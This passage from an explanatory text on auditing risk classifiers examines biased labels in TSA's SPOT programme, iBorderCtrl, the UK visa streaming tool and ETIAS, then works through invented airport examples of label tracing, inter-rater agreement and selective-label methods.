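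Officers worked in pairs, watching the queue and chatting briefly with passengers. TSA estimated that they needed less than 30 seconds per person. They gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception that stood out from other passengers' behavior, and for some aspects of appearance. A passenger who reached a set number of points got a pat-down, a bag search and a longer conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If the points reached a second threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.

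A referral therefore records that officers noticed enough of the listed signs, but TSA's strategic plan described the aim as finding people with "the intent to do harm".

TSA trained its officers to recognise 94 signs, and 21 of the 25 officers whom GAO interviewed said different officers could interpret some of them differently. Over two years, officers made between 0 and 26 referrals per 160 hours of work. The airport where they worked explained more of this variation than their experience, performance scores or background. TSA suggested this was because passengers and local police differ between airports. That may be true, but TSA had no suitable data to show it. A classifier trained on the referrals could learn the habits of officers at each airport along with any real signs of danger.

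Managers can also influence such labels. An internal inquiry at Newark airport found no evidence of a quota, but most officers there complained that their managers cared only about increasing referrals and calls to the police. An auditor should ask what officers gained by flagging someone.

### "Nine times more likely"

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, commissioned a study to test whether SPOT worked. Its researchers counted a passenger as high-risk if officers found a forged document or a serious prohibited or illegal item, or if police made an arrest. Over eleven months, officers at 43 airports put 71,589 randomly chosen passengers through the SPOT referral process. The researchers compared them with 23,265 passengers whom officers had referred in the usual way. Larry Willis, who managed the research for DHS, told Congress that a high-risk traveller was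 nine times more likely to be identified by SPOT than by random screening (*Testimony of Mr. Larry Willis*, 2011).

The study also included random searches, which gave an estimated base rate of about 1 high-risk passenger in 750. If the ninefold figure refers to this combined definition of high risk, about 1.2% of SPOT referrals were of high-risk passengers.

The base rate also gives an estimate of how many high-risk passengers SPOT missed. About 1.3 billion people went through the SPOT airports in 2011 and 2012. GAO counted 61,000 referrals at 49 airports that accounted for roughly three-quarters of the total, so officers probably made about 80,000 in all. If 1 in 750 passengers was high-risk by the study's definition, there were about 1.7 million of them. If 1.2% of referrals were high-risk, SPOT found about 1,000 of these passengers, or fewer than one in a thousand. X-ray machines and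 document checks may have caught many of the others. These figures are rough, since the 43 airports may not have been typical, but they show that a program can do nine times better than chance and still find very few of the high-risk passengers.

### How officers spoiled the comparison

GAO obtained the data, repeated much of the analysis and judged the comparison inconclusive, partly because of timing. TSA let local officials volunteer their airports and choose the checkpoints and hours. When random searches fell behind schedule, it added 18 more airports more than seven months into the study. As a result, 61% of the random searches took place from July to September, compared with 33% of the SPOT referrals. If summer holidaymakers are less likely to carry forged documents, this would make SPOT look better than it was.

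The officers also knew why they were searching each person. Suppose 1% of people in both groups carry something prohibited, and officers find 90% of these items when they are suspicious but only 45% when a protocol requires the search. SPOT would then appear twice as good as chance even if the signs predicted nothing.

The comparison of arrests had a more basic flaw. Suppose officers refer a passenger at four points and call the police at six (the real thresholds are secret). A passenger already referred for suspicious behaviour needs only two more points before officers call the police, while a randomly chosen passenger usually starts at zero and needs six. Since the police can arrest only passengers they encounter, this rule alone would produce more arrests in the SPOT group.

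The reasons for arrest also differed. Every randomly chosen passenger whom the police arrested had a forged document or a prohibited item. Most SPOT arrests were for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants, public drunkenness or disorderly conduct. The study put SPOT's advantage over random selection at 4 to 52 times, depending on the outcome measured. Willis gave a base rate of one arrest per 10,000 passengers, which implies only about seven arrests in the random group. A few more or fewer arrests in that group would have considerably changed any multiple based on them.

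Some passengers in the random group were not chosen at random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Officials elsewhere excluded types of passengers they thought it unreasonable to search. If these were low-risk people, as GAO thought possible, excluding them would have raised the random group's hit rate and made SPOT look worse. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check the procedure, nine of them in the last two months.

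A better test would keep the random searches but have someone who doesn't know the signs choose the passengers for them. A separate team would search everyone in the same way, without knowing why each passenger was chosen. Random and sign-based searches would run at the same checkpoints during the same hours, and only the search team's findings would count. Rarer outcomes would require more random searches.

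Even a perfect test of this kind would measure the ability to find contraband and forged documents, not terrorists. A 2008 study for the Defense Department, which GAO cites, had already warned against treating the two as equivalent. TSA said that 50 to 60 referrals had gone to other agencies to investigate possible links to terrorism, but that it rarely, if ever, learned the results.

### Signs associated with lower risk

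DHS also tested the individual signs, using 247,630 referrals from 2006 to 2010. It reported that 14 of 41 indicators were associated with at least one of the high-risk outcomes. GAO analysed the full set of referrals and found 18 such indicators, but also 20 associated with a lower chance of at least one outcome. An indicator can be on both lists because each was tested against four outcomes. With 41 indicators, that makes 164 comparisons, of which about eight would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% level.

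The 20 negative results don't prove that officers were giving points for signs of innocence. As with New York's "furtive movements" box, the data covered only people whom officers had already picked out. The database also had room for only eight behaviours per passenger, and GAO considered it too unreliable to support a conclusion in either direction.

Randomly chosen passengers would give a fairer test of each indicator, but the study had too few of them. Only about 8%, or some 5,700 people, showed any indicator. If the indicators were unrelated to risk, about eight of these people would have been high-risk, far too few to test 41 indicators separately.

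### The agency's reply

GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until TSA had scientific evidence that the signs worked. It pointed to reviews covering more than 400 studies, in which people who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time. It also cited a small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country. Officers there questioned passengers selected for their behaviour more often than passengers selected at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with people who had similar physical attributes, and they concluded that the officers had mostly been profiling.

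DHS rejected the recommendation. It argued that most of the research concerned trivial lies told in laboratories, whereas an attacker at an airport has much at stake. It also said that SPOT looked for fear and stress, not lies, and that the evidence linking behaviour to simple emotions is stronger. The second argument has some merit, but many people are afraid of flying or of missing their plane. Even if officers recognise fear reliably, they still need to know what share of frightened passengers are dangerous.

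The 2011 study became the programme's main defence. TSA's head, John Pistole (2014), told a member of Congress that the study had validated the scientific principles behind behaviour detection. GAO had already explained why the study could not establish this.

TSA later shortened its list to 36 indicators, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open, and cited 178 sources in support. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) examined all 178 and found that 137 were items such as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and screenshots of medical websites. Only three sources provided valid evidence for the indicators TSA had cited them for, and these covered eight of the 36. TSA had no valid evidence for the other 28, which may or may not work.

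The agency nevertheless began training screeners on the revised list in August 2017, according to HSToday. But it reduced the number of specialist officers from 3,131 to 2,660. Another GAO review from that year, also titled *Aviation Security*, reports that TSA had begun covert tests of whether officers noticed certain signs. The agency had completed a first phase at four airports and planned no more. Such tests can show whether officers notice the signs on the list, but not whether those signs identify dangerous people.

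### Lies told on request

SPOT's officers never knew what a passenger intended. Researchers can avoid this problem by telling volunteers whether to lie, as the EU-funded iBorderCtrl project did. Its designers wanted travellers from outside the EU to answer questions from an animated border guard before their trip, while software looked for signs of deception in video of their answers.

*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes training an early version on 32 volunteers. Each packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions, such as "When were you born?" and "What is in your case?" They saw a still picture of a guard and heard the questions in a synthetic voice. Fifteen volunteers answered truthfully as themselves. The other 17 received a false name, a short life history and an invented relative, and an accomplice put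 a forbidden item in a perfume box in their luggage. The item was a test tube representing a biohazard, soap powder representing drugs, or a food or farm product such as seeds.

The software divided the videos into 86,586 one-second pieces and summarised each with 38 measurements of the eyes, face and head angle. In the first test, which mixed pieces from all the volunteers, the network classified about 97% correctly. The second test used people left out of the training data, one liar and one truth-teller at a time. Accuracy fell to 74% for liars and 76% for truth-tellers.

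The first figure is too high because each volunteer contributed about 2,700 pieces of video and belonged to only one group. A network that learned to recognise someone's face would also be able to predict their label. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that pieces of the same interviews were in both the training and the test data. An auditor should always ask whether developers split the data by person or only by piece of video.

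The second figure is fairer but is based on nine pairs of people. Scores for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%, and five of the 18 were 50% or lower. The researchers also adjusted the cut-offs for calling an answer truthful or deceptive by hand, using data from the same experiment, which may have made the results look better.

The network could also have learned to treat women as more deceptive, because seven of the ten women in the sample lied, compared with 10 of the 22 men. The test results are consistent with this. On average, the network scored 87% on lying women and 57% on lying men. It scored 80% on truthful men but 38% on the only truthful woman tested. Far too few people were tested to prove that the network used gender, but an auditor who saw these results should ask for a balanced test. The Intercept (2019) reported that the researchers acknowledged the imbalance. It also described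 heavily redacted project files, which later became the subject of a court case.

### What an acted lie leaves out

The label "deceptive" correctly records what the researchers asked a volunteer to do, but the liars also had to remember a biography they had just learned, while the truth-tellers could talk about their own lives. The network may have detected the effort of remembering. A real smuggler travelling under their own name would lie about the suitcase but would not have to remember a false date of birth.

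The volunteers also had little to lose. A real smuggler risks prison, and an honest traveller may be terrified that a guard will turn them away. The training data included no truthful people with that fear, so the network had no examples to teach it to tell fear from deceit.

The proportion of liars was also unrealistic. If 100 of every 100,000 travellers were lying about something serious, software with the accuracy measured in the second test would flag 74 of them along with about 24,400 honest people, a precision of 0.3%.

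Border guards could get better labels by searching the suitcases of randomly chosen travellers after the interview. They would then know whether each person had told the truth about the contents, without asking anyone to act out a lie. The search would not reveal whether someone had lied about the purpose of their trip.

### How refusals produce more refusals

Immigration departments have large archives of earlier decisions, which are convenient as labels because they have already been collected. The UK Home Office used a "streaming" tool that rated visa applications green, amber or red. Officials made the final decisions but examined applications with a higher risk rating more closely. Nationality could raise the rating, and the department kept an unpublished list of nationalities it considered riskier.

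The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, challenged the tool in court with help from the legal organisation Foxglove. They argued that it discriminated by nationality and that its use of earlier refusals created a feedback loop. The Home Office did not accept these allegations, but it withdrew the tool in August 2020, before a court could rule, and promised to redesign the process. Outsiders therefore know that nationality affected the ratings, but not exactly how much weight earlier refusals had.

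An invented example shows how such a loop can work. Countries A and B each have 1,000 applicants a year, 100 of whom don't qualify for a visa. When officials look more closely, they catch more of the unqualified applicants, but they also find more small gaps in the paperwork of people who do qualify:

| Rating | Unqualified people refused | Qualified people refused | Total refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
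| Green | 50 | 18 | 68 |
| Amber | 65 | 45 | 110 |
| Red | 80 | 90 | 170 |

The tool rates a country green if it had fewer than 80 refusals the year before, amber if it had 80 to 99, and red if it had 100 or more. Both countries start green. Then a dishonest agent in country A submits 22 extra applications with forged papers. Officials catch them all, which brings A's total to 90. The agent goes out of business, but A is now amber, so the next year officials refuse 110 people. That makes A red, and from then on they refuse 170 people every year.

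Country B stays at 68. Officials now refuse 2.5 times as many applicants from A, although the two countries have the same number of unqualified applicants. More than half of the people they refuse from A qualify. A classifier trained on these decisions would learn to rate applicants from A as a greater risk, and it would score well when tested on the following year's refusals.

The department could break the loop by having officials examine a random sample from both countries with equal care and without seeing the ratings. They would then refuse similar numbers from each. This would not show which individual decisions were correct, because a refusal is still an official's judgement.

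### Europe's written risk indicators

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) will require visitors who don't need a visa to apply online for permission to travel. Besides checking applications against databases and a watch list, the software will compare them with written risk indicators. An auditor can therefore read the rule directly instead of reconstructing it from labels.

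Under the 2018 regulation that created ETIAS, the European Commission defines the risks, which concern security, illegal immigration and epidemics. It draws on evidence from member states and on statistics about groups of travellers with unusually high rates of overstaying or refusal. A central unit at Frontex, the EU's border agency, then turns the risks into indicators that combine details such as age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job.

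The unit must assess each indicator before and after using it. No indicator may rest solely on age or sex, or use information that reveals someone's race, religion or political opinions. Nationality can still act as a proxy for ethnicity, and a Dutch court has barred border police from using ethnicity to select travellers. If an application matches an indicator, a national official must assess the person individually and may not refuse permission because of the match alone. The EU's highest court has ruled out self-learning systems for comparable checks on air passengers' data.

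The statistics behind an indicator matter as much as its wording. Using refusals to set indicators could create the same loop as in the UK example, because a refusal is an official's decision. Overstays are travellers' own actions, and the EU's Entry/Exit System is meant to record them for all short-stay visitors from outside the EU. Even so, an indicator based on overstays can be weak evidence about a person. As with Chicago's list, a group's rate can be several times the average while nearly all its members do nothing wrong.

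ETIAS has not started. Euronews reported in August 2026 that the EU had postponed the launch indefinitely (*Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again*, 2026). Corry attributed the delay to technical failures in the Entry/Exit System and expected officials to discuss a revised plan in September (*European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*, 2026). In mid-October, Rowland reported that there was still no launch date and a start in 2026 was unlikely (*ETIAS*, 2026).

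The delay lets officials test some indicators before these affect anyone. They could apply the parts based on age, sex and nationality to past visitors, then compare the overstay rates of those who match and those who don't. ETIAS did not screen these visitors, so its refusals can't have distorted the result. But the technical failures may have left gaps in the exit records, and the software could count a missing exit as an overstay. Officials can't test the parts based on education and work until travellers supply that data in their ETIAS applications.

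### Journeys that look suspicious

The US Border Patrol flags drivers for the routes they take, much as the NSA's analysts looked for phones that travelled like a courier's. In November 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Border Patrol was collecting number-plate records from a network of roadside cameras, some hidden in traffic equipment. An algorithm flagged vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. Agents could then ask local police to stop the driver.

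The agency said it used plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that law and internal policy governed their use. The Associated Press described drivers whom police had stopped and searched without finding anything illegal. These cases show that the flags can be wrong, but not how often. The Associated Press also did not establish whether the algorithm learned from past stops or simply used a list of routes that agents considered suspicious.

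According to the Associated Press, police often gave another reason for the stop, such as speeding, a failure to signal or an air freshener hanging from the mirror. This could make the records unusable as training data. If the form lists speeding as the reason, an auditor can't tell that a flag led to the stop, and so can't calculate how often flagged drivers were carrying drugs. If police find drugs, a developer might conclude that minor traffic offences predict smuggling.

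US police generally can't search randomly chosen cars without consent or a legal reason, so they can't repeat the airport experiment on the road. But the cameras record ordinary drivers as well as suspects, so an auditor could count everyone who took a flagged route in a given month, including commuters, delivery drivers and people visiting relatives. To estimate the precision of the flags, the auditor would also need agents to log, before each stop, which pattern the vehicle matched, and to record the result of every search that followed.

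## Measuring how far the labels depart from the truth

A log that ties each flag to the result of a search lets an auditor measure how often the labels are wrong. An invented airport shows how large the error can be and what it costs to find. In a year, 100,000 travellers pass through, and 100 of them are smuggling. Officers believe that people who buy their ticket the day before a flight are suspicious, and mostly on that basis they refer 2,058 travellers for a search. The searches, which in this example never miss anything, find 60 smugglers and clear 1,998 other people. Customs stores those results in its own database. A developer who has only the list of referrals uses it as labels and trains a classifier on booking records. The classifier flags 95% of the travellers whom officers referred and 0.1% of the rest:

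| | Travellers | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Smugglers whom officers referred | 60 | 57 |
| Other people whom officers referred | 1,998 | 1,898 |
| Smugglers whom officers let pass | 40 | 0.04 |
| Other people whom officers let pass | 97,902 | 98 |
| Total | 100,000 | 2,053 |

Officers had referred 1,955 (57 + 1,898) of the 2,053 flagged people, so precision against the labels is 95%. Only about 57 of the 2,053 are smugglers, so precision against the truth is 2.8%.

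The last column assumes that, among the people officers referred, the classifier is as likely to flag a smuggler as anyone else, and that the same holds among the people they let pass. A classifier that had learned real signs of smuggling could do only slightly better. Even if it flagged all 100 smugglers, they would make up only 4.9% of its 2,053 flags.

The flags still have some value, since a flagged traveller's 2.8% chance of being a smuggler is 28 times the base rate. An airport could reasonably use them to decide whose bags to open, but they would not justify telling a court that a flagged traveller is 95% likely to be a smuggler.

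An auditor who starts with only the 95% figure can run six tests, roughly in order of cost:

| Test | What it needs | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace labels to evidence | The files behind a random sample of labels | How many labels rest on an outcome | Complete paperwork can support a false label |
| Restate the label | The labelling guide and the list of features | Whether the label means anything beyond the cue | The new definition may be impossible to check |
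| Retrain without the cue | The training data and code | How far the score depends on the cue | Other features can stand in for it |
| Relabel blind | A second group and the original material | Whether people apply the rule alike | People who share a mistake agree |
| Compare groups | Outcomes for each group | Who bears the errors | Searches may not cover comparable people |
| Check a random sample | Power to search people nobody suspects | What everyone missed | Rare cases need very large samples |

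### Tracing labels to their evidence

The auditor draws 200 of the 2,058 referrals at random and looks up each one in the customs database. On average, about six of the 200 will be smugglers. Finding six would put the true share between about 1% and 6%, which is enough to rule out 95%. The check takes a few days of clerical work and needs no access to the classifier.

Missing files make the result less certain. Suppose the auditor can find only 170 of the 200 search records, and five of those record a smuggler. The share of smugglers in the full sample could then be anywhere from 2.5%, if none of the missing 30 was a smuggler, to 17.5%, if all were. Reporting the full range is safer than leaving out the missing cases, because officers may keep better records when they find something.

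The auditor should also note what kind of evidence each file contains. Some files will record a search, while others may contain only the officer's reason for the referral or an earlier label copied from another list. California's auditor could check whether a document supported each gang entry, but not whether the person belonged to a gang.

The auditor also needs to trace the negative labels. The training data mark 97,942 travellers as "not a smuggler", but nobody searched any of them.

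### Restating the label

The auditor asks the developer to define the label without mentioning any of the classifier's input features. Suppose the developer's documents define a smuggler as "a traveller whose booking pattern indicates smuggling". A classifier that uses booking records could be perfectly accurate by that definition even if nobody carried anything illegal. SKYNET's "interesting" travellers had the same circular definition. "Had undeclared goods in their luggage when searched" is acceptable because it doesn't mention bookings. If nobody can write a definition like this, the label only restates the cue.

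The definition "intends to smuggle on a later trip" passes the test because it doesn't mention booking data, but it is useless for an audit because no search could confirm it.

Restating a label can also show whether labellers were recording a fact or making a judgement. "Bought the ticket yesterday" is a fact, while "deserves a search" is a judgement about what officers should do. *Judging facts, judging norms* gives examples of developers collecting factual labels for systems that then make judgements, and describes a common assumption that predicting the facts is enough. If the classifier's users mistake one kind of label for the other, its flags could mislead them even when the airport officers' labels are accurate.

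### Is "terrorist" one measurable thing?

An officer can usually settle whether someone is smuggling by opening a bag, but it is much harder to settle whether someone is a terrorist. US law defines international terrorism partly by whether violent or dangerous acts "appear to be intended" to intimidate or coerce, which requires a judgement about motive. The Global Terrorism Database, which many researchers use, counts only acts by non-state actors. A Saudi law of 2014 counted calls for atheism as terrorism. Two agencies could each label people accurately by their own definitions, and a classifier trained on both sets of labels would learn a mixture of the two definitions that neither agency intended.

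Philosophers of science split the problem into several questions, and an auditor can ask each of them about a label:

- Construct legitimacy: is there good reason to treat these cases as one kind of thing? People who plant bombs, lend money and treat the wounded may have little in common except the label.
- Criterion validity: does the measure agree with other accepted measures of the same thing? If two classifiers for "terrorist" pick out very different people, at least one has a problem, or they are measuring different things.
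- Construct validity: does the measure track what it is supposed to track? A classifier that follows travel habits fails if it finds frequent travellers whatever their loyalties.

A label's validity can also change over time if analysts start using it more broadly. For example, "member" might mean only fighters when they start a list and later include police and rescue workers.

Some philosophers conclude that agencies should use such software only to find people already known to be terrorists, not to identify new ones. The argument is strong against "terrorist" as a training label but weaker against narrower labels that someone could check, such as "fired on a patrol" or "appears on the group's payroll". Searching only for known individuals also leaves open how they got onto the list.

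Even "smuggler" may cover different things. Suppose that 70 of the airport's 100 smugglers carry untaxed cigarettes and 30 carry drugs, and that officers caught 60 smugglers, 55 with cigarettes and five with drugs. Officers then caught 79% of the cigarette smugglers and 17% of the drug couriers. If the airport bought the classifier to stop drugs, the overall detection rate of about 57% would be the wrong figure.

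### Retraining without the cue

To find out how much the classifier depends on the officers' rule, the auditor deletes the time of booking from the data, retrains the classifier and sets it to flag the same number of people. Suppose only 823 of the people it now flags had been referred, so precision against the labels falls from 95% to 40%. Most of the original precision evidently came from the time of booking.

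A drop may be small only because the classifier can infer the deleted cue from other features. If late tickets cost more or come from certain websites, for example, it can use the fare or the website to work out when someone booked. The auditor can check for this by training another model to predict the deleted cue from the remaining features. If that model succeeds, the auditor also has to remove the features that reveal the cue before the test can show much.

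The drop also doesn't show that the cue is bad. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, worked out when deleting a feature helps. They imagine two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person has probably committed fewer crimes, because crimes there more often lead to arrest, but is more likely to be arrested again. If the neighbourhood has little effect on crime, a model that uses it will predict arrests better and crimes worse than one that doesn't.

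For models that are linear in a feature, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues propose deleting the feature if, with the other features held equal, it rises with the label and falls with the truth, or the reverse. Developers can calculate the feature's relation to the label, but they usually have to assume its relation to the truth. When the researchers tested the idea on data from 25,918 people arrested for felonies, they had to simulate who actually reoffended. They also show that extra features generally help if labels differ from the truth only by independent random noise.

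At the airport, travellers referred by officers were 29 times as likely to be smuggling as the average traveller. Late booking may therefore be a real sign of smuggling, and a classifier without it could find fewer smugglers. A fall in the label score does not give an auditor enough reason to recommend deleting it.

### Blind relabelling and chance agreement

Next, the auditor gives the records of 10,000 randomly chosen travellers to a second group of officers, without telling them whom the first group referred. On average, such a sample includes 206 people whom the first group referred. Suppose the second group also picks 206, and 170 people are picked by both groups. The groups then agree on 99.3% of travellers, but most of that agreement is on people neither group referred.

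Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each group picked 2.06% of travellers at random, both would pick the same person 0.04% of the time and both would let the same person pass 95.92% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 95.96%, and kappa is (99.28 − 95.96) ÷ (100 − 95.96), or 0.82. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the customary standards, by which a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. For more than two labellers, auditors can use Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.

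Now suppose a different second group is never wrong and picks exactly the ten smugglers in the sample:

| Second group | On both lists | Only on the first | Only on the second | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers who learned the same rule | 170 | 36 | 36 | 99.3% | 0.82 |
| A team that is never wrong | 6 | 200 | 4 | 98.0% | 0.05 |

The officers who share the rule of thumb get a high agreement score, although only about five of the 170 people they agree on are smugglers. The perfect team gets a score close to zero. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), high agreement suggests that labellers understood the instructions in the same way. Low agreement doesn't reveal which group is wrong.

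Measuring accuracy requires comparing the labels with better evidence. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports agreement and accuracy separately for people rating computer-written text. All three raters agreed 81% of the time, and their average accuracy was 91% on 210 examples that a more expert team had labelled. Even that accuracy is only agreement with experts. At the airport, the search results would be the better evidence.

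Kappa is hard to interpret when a label is rare. In *BAIT* (2026), two people looked for signs of cognitive bias in 50 news articles. They agreed on 45 articles for one kind of bias, which one person marked in three articles and the other in four. Chance alone would have produced 87% agreement, so kappa was only 0.23. In a similar case in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three people were unanimous 84% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was 0.25 and so uncertain that it could have been zero.

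Some researchers respond with a measure that doesn't account for how rare each label is. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses one to score agreement between people checking translations, nearly all of which were acceptable. For two categories, the measure is twice the raw agreement, minus one. It would give the airport's officers and the perfect team a score of 0.96, though only six names appear on both lists. For a rare and serious label, an auditor should publish how many names both groups picked, how many neither picked, and how many each group picked alone.

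The totals can also show a difference in strictness. For another kind of bias in *BAIT*, one person marked 24 articles and the other 11, which suggests that they needed different amounts of evidence. The airport could fix that kind of disagreement with clearer instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that no agreement statistic can make an ambiguous instruction reliable. The auditor should also calculate agreement from each person's first, independent answers, because agreement reached after colleagues discuss the difficult cases partly reflects who argued best.

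### Comparing errors across groups

Suppose 20,000 of the airport's travellers are seasonal workers, who often book late because employers call them at short notice. They smuggle exactly as often as everyone else:

| | Seasonal workers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Smugglers | 20 | 80 |
| Smugglers whom officers referred | 12 | 48 |
| Other people whom officers referred | 1,199 | 799 |
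| False positive rate of the referrals | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Precision of the referrals | 1.0% | 5.7% |

If the classifier flags 95% of the travellers labelled positive in each group and 0.1% of the rest, comparing its flags with the labels will show no difference between the groups. But it will wrongly flag 5.8% of innocent seasonal workers and 1.0% of other innocent travellers. An auditor can discover this disparity only from the search results.

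The gap in precision is a warning sign, but officers who applied the same standard to everyone could also produce it if seasonal workers smuggled less often than other people. To separate the effect of the officers' standard from that of the smuggling rate, the auditor would need random searches in both groups.

Ceccon and colleagues planted errors in public datasets to measure their effects. They also propose a three-part "data bias profile" that developers can calculate from the training data alone, even if they have no search results.

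The first measure is the difference in representation, here 80% minus 20%, or 0.6. The second is how well the other features predict a person's group. A separate model uses them to predict who is a seasonal worker, and its score is the chance that it ranks a random seasonal worker above a random other traveller. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the study's datasets, the scores ranged from 0.68 to nearly 1.

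The third part, the separation difference, looks for biased labels. Let R(A, B) be the chance that a model ranks a random positive from group A above a random negative from group B. Then

separation difference = ½ × [R(A, B) − R(B, A) + R(A, A) − R(B, B)]

If someone has wrongly switched many labels in group B, the model separates positives from negatives less well in that group, and the number rises. When the researchers deliberately switched labels, the number rose on nearly all the datasets, though the rise was barely noticeable on one about reoffending.

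At the airport, the separation difference would be zero. The classifier distinguishes referred travellers from the rest equally well in both groups, so all four chances are the same, even though the false positive rate is six times as high for seasonal workers. The measure detects errors that make labels harder to predict, but a rule of thumb that officers apply consistently makes them easier to predict. A low value is therefore weak evidence that such labels are fair. The profile's second part would be more useful because it would show that seasonal workers can be identified from booking records.

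Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that their profile has no thresholds for "too much" bias and that it may be impossible to distinguish biased data from a real difference between groups. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing first and training second. An agency that can verify only a few hundred cases should probably follow that advice, because without verified test cases it cannot tell whether a change to the model helped.

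### The price of finding what everyone missed

None of these tests can find the smugglers whom both the officers and the classifier overlooked. After 2,053 flags, 97,947 travellers remain, and about 43 of them are smuggling. That is one in about 2,280. The chance that n random searches find no smuggler is

(1 − 43 ÷ 97,947)ⁿ

The airport would need about 6,800 searches to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If each search took 13 minutes, as a referral did under SPOT, they would take officers nearly 1,500 hours and find three people on average.

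The airport also can't reliably estimate the number of smugglers from a single find. To estimate it to within about 30%, the airport would need about 43 finds, which would take roughly as many searches as there were unflagged travellers in the year. A small sample that finds nothing is easy to misread. If n random searches find no smugglers, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. After 1,000 searches that find none, there could still be nearly 300 smugglers among the unflagged travellers.

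The auditor can save money by concentrating searches where smuggling seems more likely. If 10,000 of the unflagged travellers used a few routes that accounted for half of the missed smugglers, about 1,400 random searches on those routes would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the auditor needs another rule of thumb to choose the routes, so some random searches have to continue everywhere else. The auditor must also record each person's chance of being searched and weight the results by it, counting a searched traveller who had a one-in-ten chance as ten people.

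### When outcomes exist only for the people someone chose

Without random searches, the airport knows the truth about only 2,058 people. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes the same situation in bail decisions. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have failed to return, so the known outcomes depend on earlier decisions.

Using search results instead of referrals as labels removes the 1,998 false positives, but it can reverse the bias between groups. Among the people whom officers searched, 1.0% of seasonal workers and 5.7% of others were smuggling. A classifier trained only on those people could learn that seasonal workers are less likely to smuggle than others, while one trained on referrals would learn the opposite. The two groups are in fact equally likely to smuggle. Rambachan and Roth (2020) studied how selective labels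 and biased training data affect predictions, with a simulation based on New York's stop-and-frisk records.

One way to correct for the missing outcomes is to assume that people with the same recorded details are equally likely to smuggle, whether or not officers searched them. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) use this assumption in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* to estimate how accurate and fair an algorithm could be. The assumption fails if officers noticed something that wasn't recorded, such as a nervous answer.

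The method also requires that every kind of traveller has some chance of being searched. If officers never search anyone who booked early, there are no results from which to estimate how often early bookers smuggle. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections often fail for selective labels even when the records contain everything relevant.

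An auditor who assumes nothing about the missing outcomes can only give upper and lower limits. The airport has between 60 and 98,002 smugglers, a range too wide to be useful. Limits are more informative when most outcomes are known. Liu and colleagues show that limits on some measures of accuracy and fairness can be enough to prove that a better algorithm exists. They also warn that accuracy measured only on known outcomes, including in documents that regulators rely on, may overstate real performance.

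De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some gaps with the decisions of experts who consistently agree. The airport could assume that travellers whom no officer would refer are innocent. If it assumed this of all 97,942 people whom officers let pass, it would be right 99.96% of the time, but the 40 mistakes would be the smugglers the audit was meant to find. In simulations, a later version of the method, described in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), performed best except when the experts shared a bias, which is its known failure mode.

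### Comparing strict and lenient officers

Differences between decision-makers provide better evidence. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used them to study bail. Courts assigned cases to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The lenient judges released some defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed, so the researchers could see what those defendants did. The paper's simulation suggested that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the number in jail by up to 42.0% without increasing crime.

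At a checkpoint, it is the strict officers who reveal more, because outcomes come from searches. Suppose two shifts each see 50,000 travellers, assigned at random:

| | Strict shift | Lenient shift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 1,600 | 458 | 1,142 |
| Smugglers found | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 5.5% | 0.9% |

The strict shift referred 1,142 more people and found ten more smugglers, so about 0.9% of the people whom only the strict shift would refer are smuggling. The airport can use this rate to roughly estimate what it would gain or lose by changing its standard.

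The auditor can also use this data to test the classifier, with a method that *The Selective Labels Problem* calls contraction. The auditor ranks the strict shift's 1,600 referrals by the classifier's score and keeps the top 458, the number that the lenient shift searched. If those 458 include 30 smugglers, the classifier has done better than the lenient shift, which found 25 with the same number of searches. Customs already has a search result for each of the 1,600, so the auditor doesn't have to guess any outcome. But this only tests how well the classifier narrows down the strict shift's choices, so it can't show how the classifier would perform on people whom neither shift would search.

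*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) sets out what such comparisons assume. Assignment must be as good as random, perhaps after adjusting for known differences such as the time of day. The choice of officer must affect the result only through the officer's decision. This second condition fails if the strict shift also searches bags more thoroughly.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that everyone agrees on who is most suspicious and differs only in how much suspicion justifies a referral. The strict shift would then refer everyone the lenient shift refers, plus some others. Differences in skill can break this pattern. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite research on radiologists in which skill explained about 40% of the variation in how readily they made a diagnosis.

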